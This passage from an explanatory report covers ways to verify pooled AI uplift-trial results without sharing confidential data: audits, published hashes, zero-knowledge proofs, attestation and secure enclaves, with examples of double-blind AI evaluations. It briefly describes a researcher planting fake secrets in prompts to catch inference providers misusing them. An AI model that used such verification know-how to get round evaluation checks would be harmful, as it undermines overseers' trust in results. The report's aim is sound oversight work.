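Honest mistakes are just as hard to find. Suppose B's developer forgot to take the logarithm and entered the ratio itself, 1.65. The pooled ratio would be 2.96 instead of 1.63. An analyst who could see the three effects would probably question B's entry, because a log ratio of 1.65 means a fivefold uplift.

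The methods also provide no way to check whether two outcomes mean the same thing. Svennblad and colleagues assume that the centres have put their data into matching form before the joint analysis. If one developer's result of 60 comes from a quiz and another's from eight weeks in a laboratory, the software will still average them.

Audits by an institute would help with both problems, but in a small trial they should cover every record. If a developer had altered two of 20 records and an auditor checked five at random, the auditor would have only a 45% chance of finding at least one of them. But an audit before the calculation doesn't prove that the developer later used the same file.

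The developer can fill that gap by publishing a cryptographic hash of the data file as soon as the graders finish. It would be better still if an outside firm graded the work and published the hash itself, so that the developer had no chance to change the marks first. The file should include a long random string. Without one, anyone could work out the contents of a short file by trying every possibility against the hash, since ten pass-or-fail results have only 1,024 combinations.

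A hash cannot show that the original marks were accurate, and someone still has to confirm that the submitted total came from the hashed file. An auditor could do this by repeating the calculation, or a developer could provide a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could verify facts about AI systems, and the agenda included both methods and trusted hardware.

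Trusted hardware can link a result to the program and file that produced it. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code it is running. Each developer would check the certificate before sending its encrypted records, and the program could confirm that the records matched their published hashes. This setup could do much more than add up totals. An AI grader running on the hardware could mark every trial's written plans against one rubric and release only the scores, though experts would have to test the grader first.

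The certificate doesn't show that the code is well written or that its inputs are true. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) also reports that the AI marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three companies that run AI models for customers, after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on trusted hardware. Developers have reason to be cautious about sending hazardous transcripts to a shared enclave, even if they are willing to send scores.

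### Uses in AI safety so far

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have used federated analysis, secure aggregation or differential privacy to combine participants' data from AI uplift trials. The closest projects have tested AI models without human participants.

In 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried out a secure enclave with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data that can't be shared. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used public stand-ins for confidential material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset. Each side uploaded its material along with an invented version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test using the invented versions, both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it on the originals.

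The whole process took 28 minutes. The computation took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. For an uplift pool, that stage would include agreeing on pass marks, background categories and rules for dropouts, and would presumably take months.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real confidential material that August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with unreleased prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's answers. This shows that a developer and a government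 institute can agree to compute a joint result without either revealing its secrets. The arrangement was much simpler than an uplift pool, because each test had one model and one set of prompts, and nobody had to make several companies' data comparable.

Governments have used federated analysis to study health data across borders. *Case Studies*, a Singapore government guide, describes a study involving NHS England, the US National Cancer Institute and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In such arrangements, each country runs the same approved analysis in its own secure research environment and shares only the aggregated results.

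CAISI may be the US body most likely to try something similar with uplift data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement in March on ways to evaluate AI when the data, models or tests must stay confidential. It gives "workforce or productivity uplift" as an example of what the research could help measure. It does not mention misuse trials or plans to pool results from several developers.
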